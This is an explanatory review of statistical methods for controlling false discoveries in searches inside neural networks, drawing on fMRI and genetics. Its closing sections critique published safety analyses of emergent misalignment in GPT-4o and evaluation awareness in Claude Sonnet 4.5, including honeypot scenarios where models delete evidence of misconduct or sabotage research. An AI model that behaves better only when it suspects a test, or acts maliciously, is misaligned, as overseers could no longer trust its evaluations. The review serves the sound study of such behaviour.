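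A layer's units have no natural hierarchy, so CUTTIE builds one by clustering units whose scores are correlated. It uses separate data for the clustering, so the tree is fixed before testing starts. It then tests the whole layer first and moves down to smaller clusters. A cluster passes if it carries information about the differences between cell types beyond what the rest of the layer provides. To test this, CUTTIE predicts both the cluster's scores and the true accessibility from all the other units, and checks whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated.

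They first tried this in a simulation with 32 units where they knew which ones carried information. The FWER stayed close to the intended 5%. Taking the units with the highest average scores selected at least one wrong unit almost every time, even though in most scenarios the researchers set the number of units to select to the correct value. The tree was most useful when two units were nearly redundant. It found almost every such pair at every sample size from 200 examples up, while testing units individually required at least 2,000.

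In the DNA model, CUTTIE selected 112 of 352 units across five layers. The probability of any false selection was at most 2.5%, assuming the test's predictions were accurate enough for its p-values to be valid. Each unit was scored by how much of the network's output a standard attribution method credits to it, so the result concerns units that the network appears to use. Many of the patterns that the selected units respond to match short DNA sequences known to regulate genes in the corresponding cells. These matches are encouraging independent evidence, but the researchers did not intervene on the units, and they say that a selected unit's pattern does not necessarily drive the biological differences.

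### Which comparison makes a connection exceptional

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, searched the weights of GPT-2 small instead of its activations. An attention head can pass information to a later one if the directions it writes to in the residual stream line up with those the later head reads from. Wang scored this alignment for every such pair and each of the three ways a head can receive information, for a total of 28,512 candidate connections. Wang then used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at a 5% false discovery rate, which selected 1,051 of them.

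That number depends almost entirely on the null hypothesis. Wang compared each connection with the median and spread of others of the same kind, separated by the same number of layers, so the 1,051 are exceptional among trained connections. Wang chose this comparison because 47% of the candidates, or about 13,400, scored at least two standard deviations above the alignment expected if the two heads' directions were randomly rotated. An untrained network has that same chance alignment, so the 13,400 are connections that differ from what an untrained network would have.

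The 5% rate assumes that typical scores follow a normal distribution. If the real distribution has a longer upper tail, some of the 1,051 selected connections are typical ones whose scores fall in that tail. Aligned weights also show only that two heads could communicate. Wang then tested a group of 30 heads that a clustering algorithm had identified from the selected connections. Freezing their outputs at average values destroyed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy repeated random sequences, compared with a median of 1.9% for five random groups matched for size and layer. This is good evidence about the group as a whole, but it does not confirm any single connection.

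### Certifying a score while watching it

Researchers often look at results as they arrive and stop when the answer seems clear. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only if they fix the number of prompts beforehand. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. Researchers can therefore check the results as often as they like and stop at any time.

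*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) used confidence sequences to evaluate circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. The score was *recovery*, the fraction of the logit difference between the altered and original prompts that patching restores. If patching restores 3 logits of a 7-logit difference, recovery is 0.43. Because the method needs scores with fixed limits, Asiaee counted values below 0 as 0 and values above 1 as 1. The average therefore doesn't reflect how far a patch moves the logits in the wrong direction or overshoots.

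The simpler of two methods uses Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for the largest variation that scores between 0 and 1 could have. The other is based on betting, and gives shorter intervals when the scores vary little. Suppose a researcher wants to rule out an average recovery of 0.90. They start with a capital of 1 and, after each prompt, multiply it by

1 + λ × (score − 0.90),

where λ is the size of the bet, which they choose before seeing the score. If the true average is 0.90, the bets are fair, and the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Reaching 20 therefore rules out 0.90 with 95% confidence. Asiaee capped λ at 0.5. With scores around 0.972 and the maximum bet, the capital grows by 3.6% per prompt and reaches 20 after about 85 prompts. The actual procedure, which starts with no bet and adjusts as it goes, needed 102.

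| Heads in circuit | Estimated recovery | Prompts to certify at least 0.90 | Prompts to certify at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

The Hoeffding method took 1,875 prompts to certify 0.90 for the 13-head circuit, 18 times as many as the betting method. Across the experiments, betting usually reduced the number of samples by a factor of 10 to 30.

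Circuits of 3 and 13 heads both passed at 0.90 and 0.95, so certification gives no reason to prefer one to the other. A circuit padded with useless heads would pass just as easily. Asiaee also describes a way to compare two circuits on the same prompts, which could establish whether the 13-head circuit's 0.972 is higher than the 3-head circuit's 0.964. But a higher score would not prove that the ten extra heads belong in the circuit. The estimate fell between three and seven heads.

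A certificate also applies only to the interventions that the researcher sampled. Asiaee took a small network that classifies handwritten digits and tested a compressed version that kept half the units of one layer. The compressed version agreed with the original 98.4% of the time when each unit's value had a 10% chance of being replaced by its value on another image, but only 55.9% when the chance was 50%.

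Asiaee tested the method's validity by running it 500 times on the digit network under several conditions. In the hardest condition, the program checked the interval after every ten samples and stopped as soon as the interval excluded a chosen value.

| Intended coverage | Actual coverage with betting and repeated checks |
|---|---|
| 99% | 99.2% |
| 95% | 96.6% |
| 90% | 93.0% |

Coverage with betting ranged from 93.0% to 100% across all conditions and always met its target. The 93.0% was for intervals with a 90% target. Asiaee did not repeat this check on GPT-2 small.

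### The cost of correcting for many sites

Certifying one circuit involves a single claim. A search involves one for every site, and a Bonferroni correction then requires narrower error limits for each. With Hoeffding's inequality and a sample size fixed in advance, estimating K averages to within ±ε, with a probability of at most δ that any of the intervals is wrong, takes

n = ln(2K/δ) / (2ε²)

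prompts per site. For scores between 0 and 1, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the numbers are as follows.

| Sites | Prompts per site | Patched runs in total | Total without correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 circuit | 738 | 738 | 738 |
| 144 heads | 1,732 | 249,408 | 106,272 |
| 32,491 edges | 2,816 | about 91.5 million | about 24 million |

The correction adds surprisingly little work because K appears inside a logarithm. It multiplies the work by 2.3 for heads and 3.8 for edges, but most of the work comes from the number of sites to patch. Allowing a test to stop at any time can add more work than the correction does. With Asiaee's Hoeffding sequence, a single claim needs about 4,170 prompts instead of 738 to reach the same precision.

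Precision is the requirement that takes the most prompts. A single edge may well restore less than 5% of the logit difference, and an interval of ±0.05 could not distinguish that effect from zero. Narrowing the interval to ±0.005 would take 100 times as many prompts. Intervals built by betting would need fewer, since the scores of most edges probably vary little. Asiaee recommends a Bonferroni correction when scanning many components but does not report a scan that uses one.

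### Controlling the FDR with e-values

The capital in a betting test is an *e-value*, a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. Large e-values are evidence against the null. Unlike p-values, e-values from successive batches of new data can be multiplied together, even if researchers look at the earlier ones before deciding whether to continue.

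The *e-BH procedure* adapts Benjamini-Hochberg to e-values. To test K sites at level α, sort the e-values from largest to smallest and find the last position k at which the e-value is at least

K / (α × k).

The procedure then reports the top k sites. With 144 heads and α = 0.1, a single head needs an e-value of at least 1,440 to pass alone, while ten heads pass together if each has an e-value of at least 144. With 32,491 edges, a single edge would need an e-value of about 325,000 to pass alone.

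This controls the FDR under any dependence between the sites. If the procedure reports R sites, each has an e-value of at least K/(αR). Each false discovery adds 1/R to the false discovery proportion (FDP), and 1/R is at most α/K times that site's e-value. The FDP is therefore at most α/K times the sum of the e-values of all the inactive sites. There are at most K inactive sites, and each has an e-value with expectation at most 1, so the FDR, which is the expected FDP, is at most α. The guarantee would hold for attention heads tested on the same prompts, whereas ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg needs them to be positively dependent.

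The high thresholds are manageable if a researcher collects evidence by betting, because the capital grows exponentially. Capital that starts at 1 and grows by 3.6% per prompt reaches 20 after 85 prompts, 144 after 141 and 1,440 after 206.

Converting existing p-values to e-values is much less efficient. A common formula is e = κ × p^(κ−1), with κ chosen in advance between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.0001 becomes an e-value of only 50. Reaching 1,440 takes a p-value of about 0.00000012, whereas the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0007. In the earlier comparison of tree procedures, which used 144 invented p-values, Benjamini-Hochberg found seven heads at 10%, or one when required to be valid under any dependence. The basic e-BH procedure would find none for any κ. A "boosted" version recovers some of this loss when the distribution of the e-values under the null is known.

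### Searches for behaviours run by AI

The largest test of e-BH on AI models examined patterns in their outward behaviour, not their internals. In the Google DeepMind paper *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to propose and investigate hypotheses about other models. One task was to find dishes whose recipes come out longer in French than in English. Another was to find prompts that make an image generator draw mostly right-handed people.

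There is no complete list of a model's behaviours, so the researchers tried to replicate each reported pattern with 100 new queries. They then estimated the false discovery rate (FDR) from the replication p-values. Useless hypotheses give p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the number of high p-values can be used to estimate how many of the hypotheses are useless.

Madras and colleagues estimated that five search methods without statistical tests had FDRs of 0.4 to 0.95. On individual tasks, the rates ranged from 0.08 to 1. These methods relied on the investigating model's own judgment of its findings. One simply asked the target model to describe its behaviour, and on one task none of the reported patterns seemed to be real.

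The researchers then gave each method half of its usual queries for the search, used the other half to test the hypotheses it proposed, and filtered the results using boosted e-BH with a 10% FDR limit. The average FDR fell to 2% or less for every method on text tasks, and to between 7% and 19% on image tasks. In the right-handedness task, one method still had an FDR of 29% (95% confidence interval 19% to 42%), clearly above the limit. Madras and colleagues suspect that some hypotheses were too vague to test properly, which no correction can fix.

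The filter also reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average. This comparison holds the total number of queries constant, so the loss includes the effect of reserving half of them for testing. Some of the lost patterns might have survived with more queries.

### When the number of hypotheses is unknown

The e-BH procedure needs the number of hypotheses, K, or an upper limit on it, before the search begins. If a researcher allows for 100 hypotheses and tests only 20, every threshold is five times higher than necessary. Using the final count instead is not generally valid, because that count may depend on the results. For example, a search that stops as soon as a useless hypothesis looks good by luck will have a small K, which lowers the threshold the lucky result has to meet.

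Madras and colleagues developed DISCO to allow the use of the final count of hypotheses tested, under certain restrictions. The search tests each hypothesis in rounds and multiplies the e-values from successive rounds. It stops testing a hypothesis once its e-value reaches a preset maximum (50 in the main experiments) or after a set number of rounds (three). In the standard version, the part of the program that decides what to test next receives only the broad range each e-value falls in. Within a range, a hypothesis's exact e-value can't influence how many others the search tests, which makes the final count usable. The remaining risk is that a useless hypothesis reaches the maximum by luck. The researchers calculate that risk and estimate that the guarantee held with about 97% probability on average.

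| Method | True discoveries, text | True discoveries, images | Estimated FDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar search, e-BH with K set in advance | 4.4 | 4.1 | 0% to 1% |
| DISCO | 7.1 | 6.9 | 0% to 1% |
| Similar search, no correction for the number of hypotheses | 7.9 | 5.9 | 1% |

DISCO found over 60% more true patterns than the comparable e-BH search. The method in the last row accepts any hypothesis whose e-value exceeds 10, however many it tests, but surprisingly its estimated FDR was still only about 1%. Most of the improvement over the untested searches may therefore come simply from testing hypotheses on new data. This probably depends on how many of the hypotheses are true. In a simulation where real patterns were rare, the same method failed to control the FDR, but DISCO controlled it. A search over thousands of edges, few of which matter, would be closer to that simulation.

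Another option is *online* FDR control, which tests each hypothesis as it arrives. Each test uses part of an error budget, and each discovery restores some of it. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) built such a rule into software for AI systems that run their own experiments. In a simulation with 2,000 hypotheses, testing each at 0.05 gave an FDR of 41%, while the online rule kept it near 1%, well below its 5% target. This wide margin suggests that the rule also misses real effects.

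Much of this could carry over to searches inside a model. For example, a researcher can test the hypothesis "This head has an average effect above 0.1 logits" in rounds, with new prompts each time. Plain e-BH would work even if all the heads shared those prompts. DISCO probably would not, because its proof requires the evidence for a useless hypothesis to be independent of the data on the others, apart from the broad ranges. DISCO would therefore need separate prompts for each head, which is practical when a program can generate them. Asiaee names FDR control with e-values as the next step for scans of individual components, especially hierarchical ones, but has not yet reported such a scan.

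## How brain imaging and genetics dealt with the same problem

Researchers in brain imaging and genetics have searched thousands of locations at several resolutions for decades. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) divides a scan into up to about 130,000 small cubes called *voxels*. It tracks a signal in each voxel that rises with blood oxygen and so with neural activity. Researchers test which voxels respond to a task, then report single voxels or larger regions.

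### A dead salmon

*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) reports an experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what each person was feeling. They then tested whether the signal in each of 8,064 voxels was higher during the photographs than during rest. They counted a voxel as active if its uncorrected p-value was below 0.001 and it belonged to a group of at least three. Sixteen voxels passed, including a cluster in the brain cavity. None passed when the researchers controlled the false discovery rate (FDR) or the family-wise error rate (FWER), even with a limit of 25%.

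At a threshold of 0.001, about eight of the 8,064 voxels should pass by chance. It isn't surprising that sixteen passed, because noise is correlated between neighbouring voxels, which makes false positives cluster. The analysis also did not account for correlation over time within each voxel, which may have made the p-values too low.

Many real studies were at risk of such errors, though a single fish can't show how often they occurred. Bennett and colleagues checked 490 fMRI articles, mostly from 2008, in five journals, and found that 71% had corrected for multiple tests. At one conference poster session, 9 of 42 studies had done so. Many of the others relied on a strict-looking threshold and a minimum cluster size. In an earlier simulation, a typical rule of this kind (p below 0.005 and at least 10 voxels) had found clusters in pure noise almost every time. Every major fMRI package already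 included proper corrections, and Bennett and colleagues suspected that researchers avoided them because they feared losing their results.

### Standard software on resting brains

The corrections also had a problem. Most fMRI studies that corrected for multiple tests used *cluster inference*. The software keeps every voxel with a p-value below an initial threshold, such as 0.01, joins adjacent voxels into clusters, and reports the clusters that are too large to be plausible as noise. The minimum cluster size is supposed to keep the FWER at 5%.

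In *Cluster failure* (2016), Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson tested how often brain imaging analyses produce false positives. They took scans of healthy people at rest and analysed them as if the people had been doing a task, so any activation they found was a false positive. They ran 3 million group analyses using the three main software packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI, and a permutation test.

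| Method | FWER when 5% was intended |
|---|---|
| Standard software, single voxels | Below 5% |
| Standard software, clusters, first threshold 0.01 | 50% or more |
| Standard software, clusters, first threshold 0.001 | Usually above 5%, but much closer |
| Permutation test, comparing two groups | About 5% |
| Permutation test, one group | About 5% in some cases, higher in others |

The standard methods for calculating how large a cluster can arise from noise assumed that the correlation between voxels falls off with distance along a bell curve and that scans are equally smooth everywhere. In real scans, the correlation extends further and the smoothness varies, so noise produces large clusters more often than these methods predict. A permutation test avoids both assumptions. Researchers shuffle people between the two groups many times and record how large the clusters are when people are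 grouped at random.

With only one group, there are no group labels to shuffle, so the test randomly flips the sign of each person's result, which is valid only if errors are symmetric around zero. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) traced the remaining false positives largely to artifacts, such as signals from a large vein. These appeared in the same place in many people, so averaging across people didn't remove them. Cleaning the data and testing in both directions brought the error rate down to about 5%, though for one site the researchers first had to retrain the cleaning software on that site's scans.

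They also found that wrong assumptions did more harm at stricter thresholds. In 18,000 analyses with a standard method, lowering the intended error rate from 5% to 1% should have removed 80% of the false positives but removed only 31%.

Critics objected that a resting brain has organised activity of its own. Nichols, Eklund and Knutsson (2017), in *A defense of using resting state fMRI as null data*, replied that such activity is part of the noise in task scans, so the software should be able to handle it. They had also compared random halves of a uniform group of people who did perform a task, and got the same false positive rates. In the 2018 study, using two pretend tasks and varying their timing between people didn't lower the rates either.

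The criticism about scale was stronger. In *FMRI Clustering and False Positive Rates* (2017), AFNI's developers argued that typical error rates were much less inflated than the highest ones, and called the original paper's conclusions "unnecessarily alarmist". That paper had also implied that its findings affected some 40,000 studies, roughly the whole fMRI literature, which the researchers corrected within weeks. In NISOx's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), Nichols roughly estimated that 15,000 papers had used cluster inference with a correction, about 3,500 of them with a first threshold of 0.01 or looser. In 2018, the researchers put the number at about 2,500 out of 23,000 studies. Nichols also estimated that 13,000 papers had made no correction, so the problem shown by the salmon study was probably more common than the one he had helped to discover.

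The first threshold a study used depended strongly on its software. In the sample behind Nichols's estimate, 53 of 68 studies using FSL had a first threshold of 0.01 or looser, compared with 28 of 298 using SPM. FSL's default was 0.01. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) pointed out in a commentary on *Cluster failure* that the resolution to which the software resampled each scan could also change the results.

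### Seventy teams and one dataset

In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), 70 teams received the same scans of 108 people making risky decisions. Each team had up to 100 days to test nine hypotheses, such as whether activity in a certain region rose with the size of a possible gain. The teams used their usual methods, and no two analysed the data in the same way. They corrected for multiple tests across the whole brain and answered yes or no for each hypothesis.

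| Hypotheses | Teams answering yes |
|---|---|
| One | 84.3% |
| Five | 21.4% to 37.1% |
| Three | 5.7% |

On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority, compared with 50% for an even split. For every hypothesis, at least four teams found a significant effect, so a researcher who wanted a positive result could have found a defensible analysis that gave one. In a prediction market, even researchers from the teams expected, on average, about 60% of answers to be positive, but under a third were.

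The teams' maps of active voxels hardly overlapped. The median similarity between two teams' maps was between 0 and 0.06, counting only voxels that at least one team had marked as active for a hypothesis. This resembles the 4% median overlap between Mahale's circuits and may have partly the same cause, since the number of active voxels ranged from zero to tens of thousands.

The underlying statistics agreed much better. Most teams had similar maps before applying a threshold, with average correlations of 0.44 to 0.85 within the largest group of teams for each hypothesis. Combining all the maps gave significant activation somewhere in the brain for eight of the nine hypotheses. Many of the disagreements therefore probably came from moderate differences near a threshold. Using the same threshold and region definitions for every team didn't remove these disagreements, because values just above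 and just below the threshold still give different answers.

Some teams had made mistakes. For two hypotheses, seven teams produced maps opposite to the majority's, and four of these teams had used a model that did not separate the effect of a gain from the effect of doing the task. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* later examined ways to combine results from many analyses of the same data, including the results from this study. These methods assume that every analysis is valid, so researchers need to check for such mistakes first.

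Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Go Figure*, recommend showing results below the threshold in fainter colours instead of hiding them. They doubt that the response is exactly zero anywhere in the brain's grey matter, much as Cohen doubted exact zeros in general. Circuit researchers could similarly publish the scores of all 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. Others could then tell whether two searches differ on which edges matter or only on where they set the threshold.

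### How much of a region is active

Even a valid cluster test shows only that at least one voxel in the cluster is active. A larger cluster looks more impressive but locates the activity less precisely, which brain researchers call the *spatial specificity paradox*. Similarly, a layer can pass a test because of one neuron, and the test doesn't identify which one.

Rosenblatt and colleagues proposed *all-resolutions inference* in 2018 to solve this problem. *Permutation-based true discovery proportions for functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging cluster analysis* (2020) explains that the method applies closed testing with Simes' rule to voxels. It gives a lower limit on the share of active voxels in any region, even one a researcher picked by zooming in after seeing the results.

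Suppose a scan has 100,000 voxels and the method has established that at most 80,000 are inactive. Then, with 95% confidence for every u at once, fewer than u inactive voxels have p-values at or below u × 0.05/80,000. For u = 160, the cut-off is 0.0001, so at most 159 inactive voxels in the whole brain can have p-values that low. For u = 16, it is 0.00001, and at most 15 can. The table applies these limits to an invented cluster.

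| Region | Voxels | Low p-values | Active voxels, at least | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cluster | 500 | 400 at or below 0.0001 | 400 − 159 = 241 | 48% |
| Its centre | 100 | 95 at or below 0.00001 | 95 − 15 = 80 | 80% |
| The rest | 400 | 305 at or below 0.0001 | 305 − 159 = 146 | 36% |

The researcher can report all three rows without further correction. The 2020 paper also offers a version that replaces Simes' rule with permutations, which reproduce the dependence in the data.

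The extra information need not reduce power. *Cluster extent inference revisited* (2022) shows that ordinary cluster inference is a special case of a method that gives such limits for every region. The improved method reports everything ordinary cluster inference does, with the same control of the FWER, and adds the share of active voxels.

Coarse findings are worth reporting even when finer ones fail. *Improving power in functional magnetic resonance imaging by moving beyond cluster-level inference* compared seven procedures on data from about 1,000 people doing seven tasks. Only tests of whole brain networks or the whole brain reached 80% power for an average effect. Tests of single connections or clusters had over 20% less power.

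### Genetic findings at several resolutions

Geneticists search for DNA variants that influence a trait such as height. They usually test each variant separately and require a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸, roughly a Bonferroni correction for a million tests. But people inherit DNA in long stretches, so neighbouring variants tend to occur together. As a result, one variant that affects height can make dozens of its neighbours significant. Counting these as separate discoveries would make the FDR nearly meaningless.

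*Multi-resolution localization of causal variants across the genome* (Sesia, Katsevich and colleagues, 2020) introduced KnockoffZoom to deal with this problem. The method divides the genome into segments and tests whether each segment carries information about the trait beyond what the rest of the genome provides. An association that comes entirely from a neighbouring segment therefore doesn't count. As a control, the method compares real variants with knockoff copies, as Enkhbayar did with SAE features. It then repeats the analysis with smaller and smaller segments. If two variants always occur together, no amount of data can show which of them matters, so the most precise finding possible is the segment that contains both. The researchers applied KnockoffZoom to data from 350,000 people in UK Biobank, a large British health database.

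KnockoffZoom controls the FDR separately at each resolution, so correct findings among the large segments don't allow more false ones among the small segments. A small segment can still pass when the larger one containing it fails, so findings can be inconsistent across resolutions.

The guarantee depends on a good model of how the variables occur together. Geneticists have well-tested models of inheritance, whereas Enkhbayar had to approximate SAE activations with a normal distribution that clearly didn't fit. Associations are also easier to interpret in genetics, because a person's height can't change the DNA they inherited.

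### What carries over to neural networks

Eklund's kind of check is much easier on a neural network, because researchers can run the network as often as they like. To test a search for features that differ between two kinds of prompts, they could take prompts of one kind, split them at random into two groups, and run the whole search. Any feature it reports is a false positive. With 1,000 repetitions, they could measure a true error rate of 5% to within about 1.4 percentage points. Asiaee did something similar with 500 runs on a small digit classifier. The random-split check keeps the trained network, so it is more realistic than a comparison with random weights.

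Researchers can also intervene on a network, whereas an fMRI scan shows which voxels are active during a task but not whether the brain needs them. All-resolutions inference with p-values from patching would therefore bound the number of sites with an effect of their own, rather than the number of active voxels in a brain region, as it would with fMRI data.

Two of the failures in fMRI could easily recur. Testing one head's average effect over a set of prompts is a one-group test, like those in which sign-flipping sometimes failed. Patching effects can be very asymmetric, for example if a head responds only to the name "Michael". Averaging over many prompts brings the distribution of the average closer to normal, but the approximation is worst for extreme values, and a Bonferroni correction for 32,491 edges depends on those values. Betting methods with valid e-values avoid this approximation,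 but they need scores with known limits.

The methods that rely on location don't carry over directly to AI models. Neighbouring voxels tend to be active together, and nearby DNA variants tend to be inherited together, so a cluster or a segment is a natural unit to test. But the numbering of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary, because swapping two heads along with their weights would leave the network's behaviour unchanged. All-resolutions inference doesn't have this limitation because it works for any set of sites. A method like KnockoffZoom would need some other grouping, such as layers or clusters of correlated units, chosen without using the test results.

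Redundancy would affect the two methods differently. All-resolutions inference combines the p-values of single sites, so it can't detect two heads that compensate for each other. KnockoffZoom tests each segment as a whole, so it can report a segment that contains two interchangeable variants. A search for circuits could likewise detect redundant heads by patching whole groups at every level.

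## What published safety claims say about their searches

AI companies now search inside their models to help judge whether a model is safe to release. They publish the results in *system cards*, the testing reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes what the company believes was the first audit of a leading language model's internals before release. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI ran a similar search to learn why training on bad advice can make a model malicious.

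The six claims compared below come from these two documents, which were chosen because they describe their searches in detail. A sample this small and selective can't show how common any practice is.

### OpenAI's search for a "toxic persona"

A model that receives further training on insecure code or wrong advice sometimes starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the SAE features responsible for this in GPT-4o. They started with 2.1 million features from the model's middle layer and narrowed them down in three stages:

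1. Compare each feature's activity on 44 test prompts before and after the extra training, averaged over nine misaligned models. Keep the 1,000 features whose activity rose most.
2. *Steer* the original GPT-4o with each of these, which means adding the feature's direction to the model's activations. Keep the 40 that produce the most misaligned answers.
3. Adjust the steering strength for each of the 40, allowing at most 10% incoherent answers. Keep the ten with the largest effect.

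The strongest feature is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona". Steering with it raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to 57%. The next four features reached 43%, 38%, 23% and 15%, and the last five reached 6% to 9%. Subtracting these features made misaligned models behave better.

All three stages used the same 44 prompts, and the last two selected features by the same effect that the paper reports. The reported effects are probably too high as a result, but selection can't plausibly account for a rise from 0% to 57%. The last five features are less certain, because pushing a model in any direction until 10% of its answers are incoherent might also produce some misaligned ones. Similarly, when Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained GPT-4o on harmless human-written code, 8% of its answers became incoherent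 and 2% misaligned. Steering with random directions to the same level of incoherence would show how much of the 6% to 9% is specific to those features. Neither the main text nor the appendix on SAEs reports such a test.

The researchers repeated the first stage on other data, ranking features by their activity on the training examples instead of the test prompts. The four strongest features ranked between 45th and 73rd out of 2.1 million, and two of the other six fell outside the top 1,000.

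They also claim that the toxic persona's activity perfectly separates misaligned models from the others. With 2.1 million features, some would do this by luck. Suppose there are nine misaligned models and nine trained on correct data. A feature that orders the 18 models at random has a 1 in 48,620 chance of putting all the misaligned ones on top, so about 43 features would do so. But the toxic persona also separated eight models that the researchers had not used in the ranking, which were trained on subtly wrong advice. With all 26 models, the expected number of lucky features falls to 0.7. This calculation treats the models as independent, which they aren't, since they all started as GPT-4o. The steering results make a coincidence much less likely still.

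The paper's abstract says that this feature "most strongly controls" emergent misalignment, but that depends on which features are compared. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined features whose activity had fallen during the extra training. One of these, an "assistant persona", restored good behaviour in misaligned models better than any other feature, reducing misaligned answers to below 1%.

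### Anthropic's search for evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than in real use. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. Anthropic wanted to know whether this awareness affected Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour even when the model didn't mention it.

The researchers trained an SAE on the model's middle layer and compared an early version of the model with the final one. The SAE probably had more than a million features, since one is numbered 1,016,802, but the card does not give the total. For each of several datasets, the researchers listed the ten features whose activity had risen most. They then chose four features for further study, labeled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety".

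These four features fill 10 of the 40 places in the lists for four datasets that test for misalignment, and none of the 20 places for flattery tests and ordinary chat questions. This pattern fits growing evaluation awareness. The lists for the misalignment tests also include features for colons in data files, fragments of words and JavaScript code, so a large rise alone doesn't show that a feature is related to being tested. The researchers judged that these four were related by reading example texts that activate each feature.

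The first four claims in the table are from Anthropic, and the last two are from Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues. Neither document gives an error rate for its search. Both SAEs cover a single layer, so neither search compared different layers or tested heads or neurons.

| Claim | Candidates | How researchers chose the reported ones | Fresh prompts? | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features for fake and fictional content became more active during training | Not stated, probably over a million | Largest rise in activity, then meaning | Not stated, but several datasets | Ordinary documents and chat questions |
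| Inhibiting evaluation awareness causes misaligned actions | 14 vectors | Four from the first search, six ad hoc, four from contrasting prompts | No, the datasets overlap with the first search | Ten random features |
| The same happens in longer automated audits | The same set of vectors | As above | Yes, 50 audit prompts | Random features |
| The four features predict behaviour without any intervention | Four features and their sum | As above | New responses to the same 100 prompts | Separate analysis without the model's responses |
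| The toxic persona controls emergent misalignment | 2.1 million features | Largest rise in activity, then largest steering effect | No, the same 44 prompts | Models trained on correct data, but no random directions |
| Its activity identifies misaligned models | 2.1 million features | As above | Partly, since some models were new | Models trained on correct data |

### What chance could have produced

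The second claim in the table comes from an experiment with *honeypots*, invented scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior from a model, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned action in any of 100 scenarios, and in more than 80 of them its output included a remark that the situation looked like a test.

The researchers then inhibited 14 vectors, one at a time, by steering the model in the opposite direction. Ten were SAE features: the four from the first search, and six they had found by ad hoc methods, such as looking at what was active when the model mentioned a test. The other four were differences between the model's activations on pairs of prompts, such as one describing a test and one describing a conversation. All 14 made the model mention tests less often. Some also led to misaligned actions, in at most 8% to 9% of scenarios. For most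 of the others, the rate was 0% or between 1% and 5%. Ten randomly chosen SAE features led to no misaligned actions, although they also made the model mention tests somewhat less often.

Sampling noise can't explain the highest rates. If inhibiting any vector at all caused misaligned actions in 1% of scenarios, a given vector would have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing eight or more in 100 scenarios. The chance of seeing such a result would still be small after trying 14 vectors. The 1% rate is a high estimate, since the random features caused no misaligned actions in 1,000 runs. Noise could explain some of the lowest rates, however, because at that rate a vector would cause two or more misaligned actions about a quarter of the time.

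The highest observed rate, 8% to 9%, probably overstates that vector's true rate because of the winner's curse. If every vector had a true rate of 3% and the results were independent, the highest of the 14 observed rates would average about 6%.

The random features test whether any equally strong push would have the same effect. Ten are too few to settle this for a single vector, because a vector with a larger effect than all ten would still have a p-value of 1/11, or 0.09, by the same formula as for randomised networks. Testing each of the ten chosen SAE features this way with a Bonferroni correction would require at least 199 random features. The result for the ten random features is also compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to 26% of all features causing misaligned actions. If the rate were 26%, two or three of the ten chosen features would cause such actions on average, even if the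 researchers had picked them at random.

The comparison is stronger for the chosen features as a group. If four of them caused misaligned actions and none of the ten random ones did, the p-value would be 0.04. If six did, it would be 0.005. These figures are somewhat too low, because several of the chosen features concern fiction or imagination and may have overlapping effects. The four vectors from pairs of prompts don't belong in this comparison because the researchers did not match their strength to that of the random features.

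A random feature may also be too weak a control. Most features are inactive on any given text, while the four from the first search are active on many parts of the test scenarios. A better control would be a feature unrelated to testing whose activity rose just as much on the honeypots. The lists from the first search contain several, including the one for colons in data files. If inhibiting those features had no effect either, the case for evaluation awareness would be much stronger.

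The choice of steering strength adds another uncertainty. Anthropic says it tuned the strengths "ad hoc" to get the largest visible effects without making the model incoherent. It steered the random features at the same strength as the chosen ones, which is a fair comparison at that strength. But if it tuned the strength by watching the chosen features, a random feature might have had a larger effect at a different strength.

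### How much the other evidence adds

The researchers repeated the honeypot experiment on other tests. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, inhibiting the vectors led to one or a few misaligned actions, compared with none before. In scenarios about financial crime, there were still none. The effects were larger in an earlier version of the model. In longer automated audits, where another AI model set up the scenarios, the strongest vectors increased concerning behaviour clearly more than random features did.

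The audits are the best of these checks because they used new prompts and a different kind of test. In the audits, two vectors, including the "fake or suspicious content" feature, each increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. This result and the size of the honeypot effect make it unlikely that the main finding is due to chance, even without a p-value.

The steering results don't show how much the features matter without steering, so the researchers took ten responses to each of the 100 honeypots from the earlier version. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features' activity predicted misaligned actions only slightly better than chance. The 1,000 responses contain less information than responses to 1,000 separate scenarios would, because responses to the same scenario tend to be similar.

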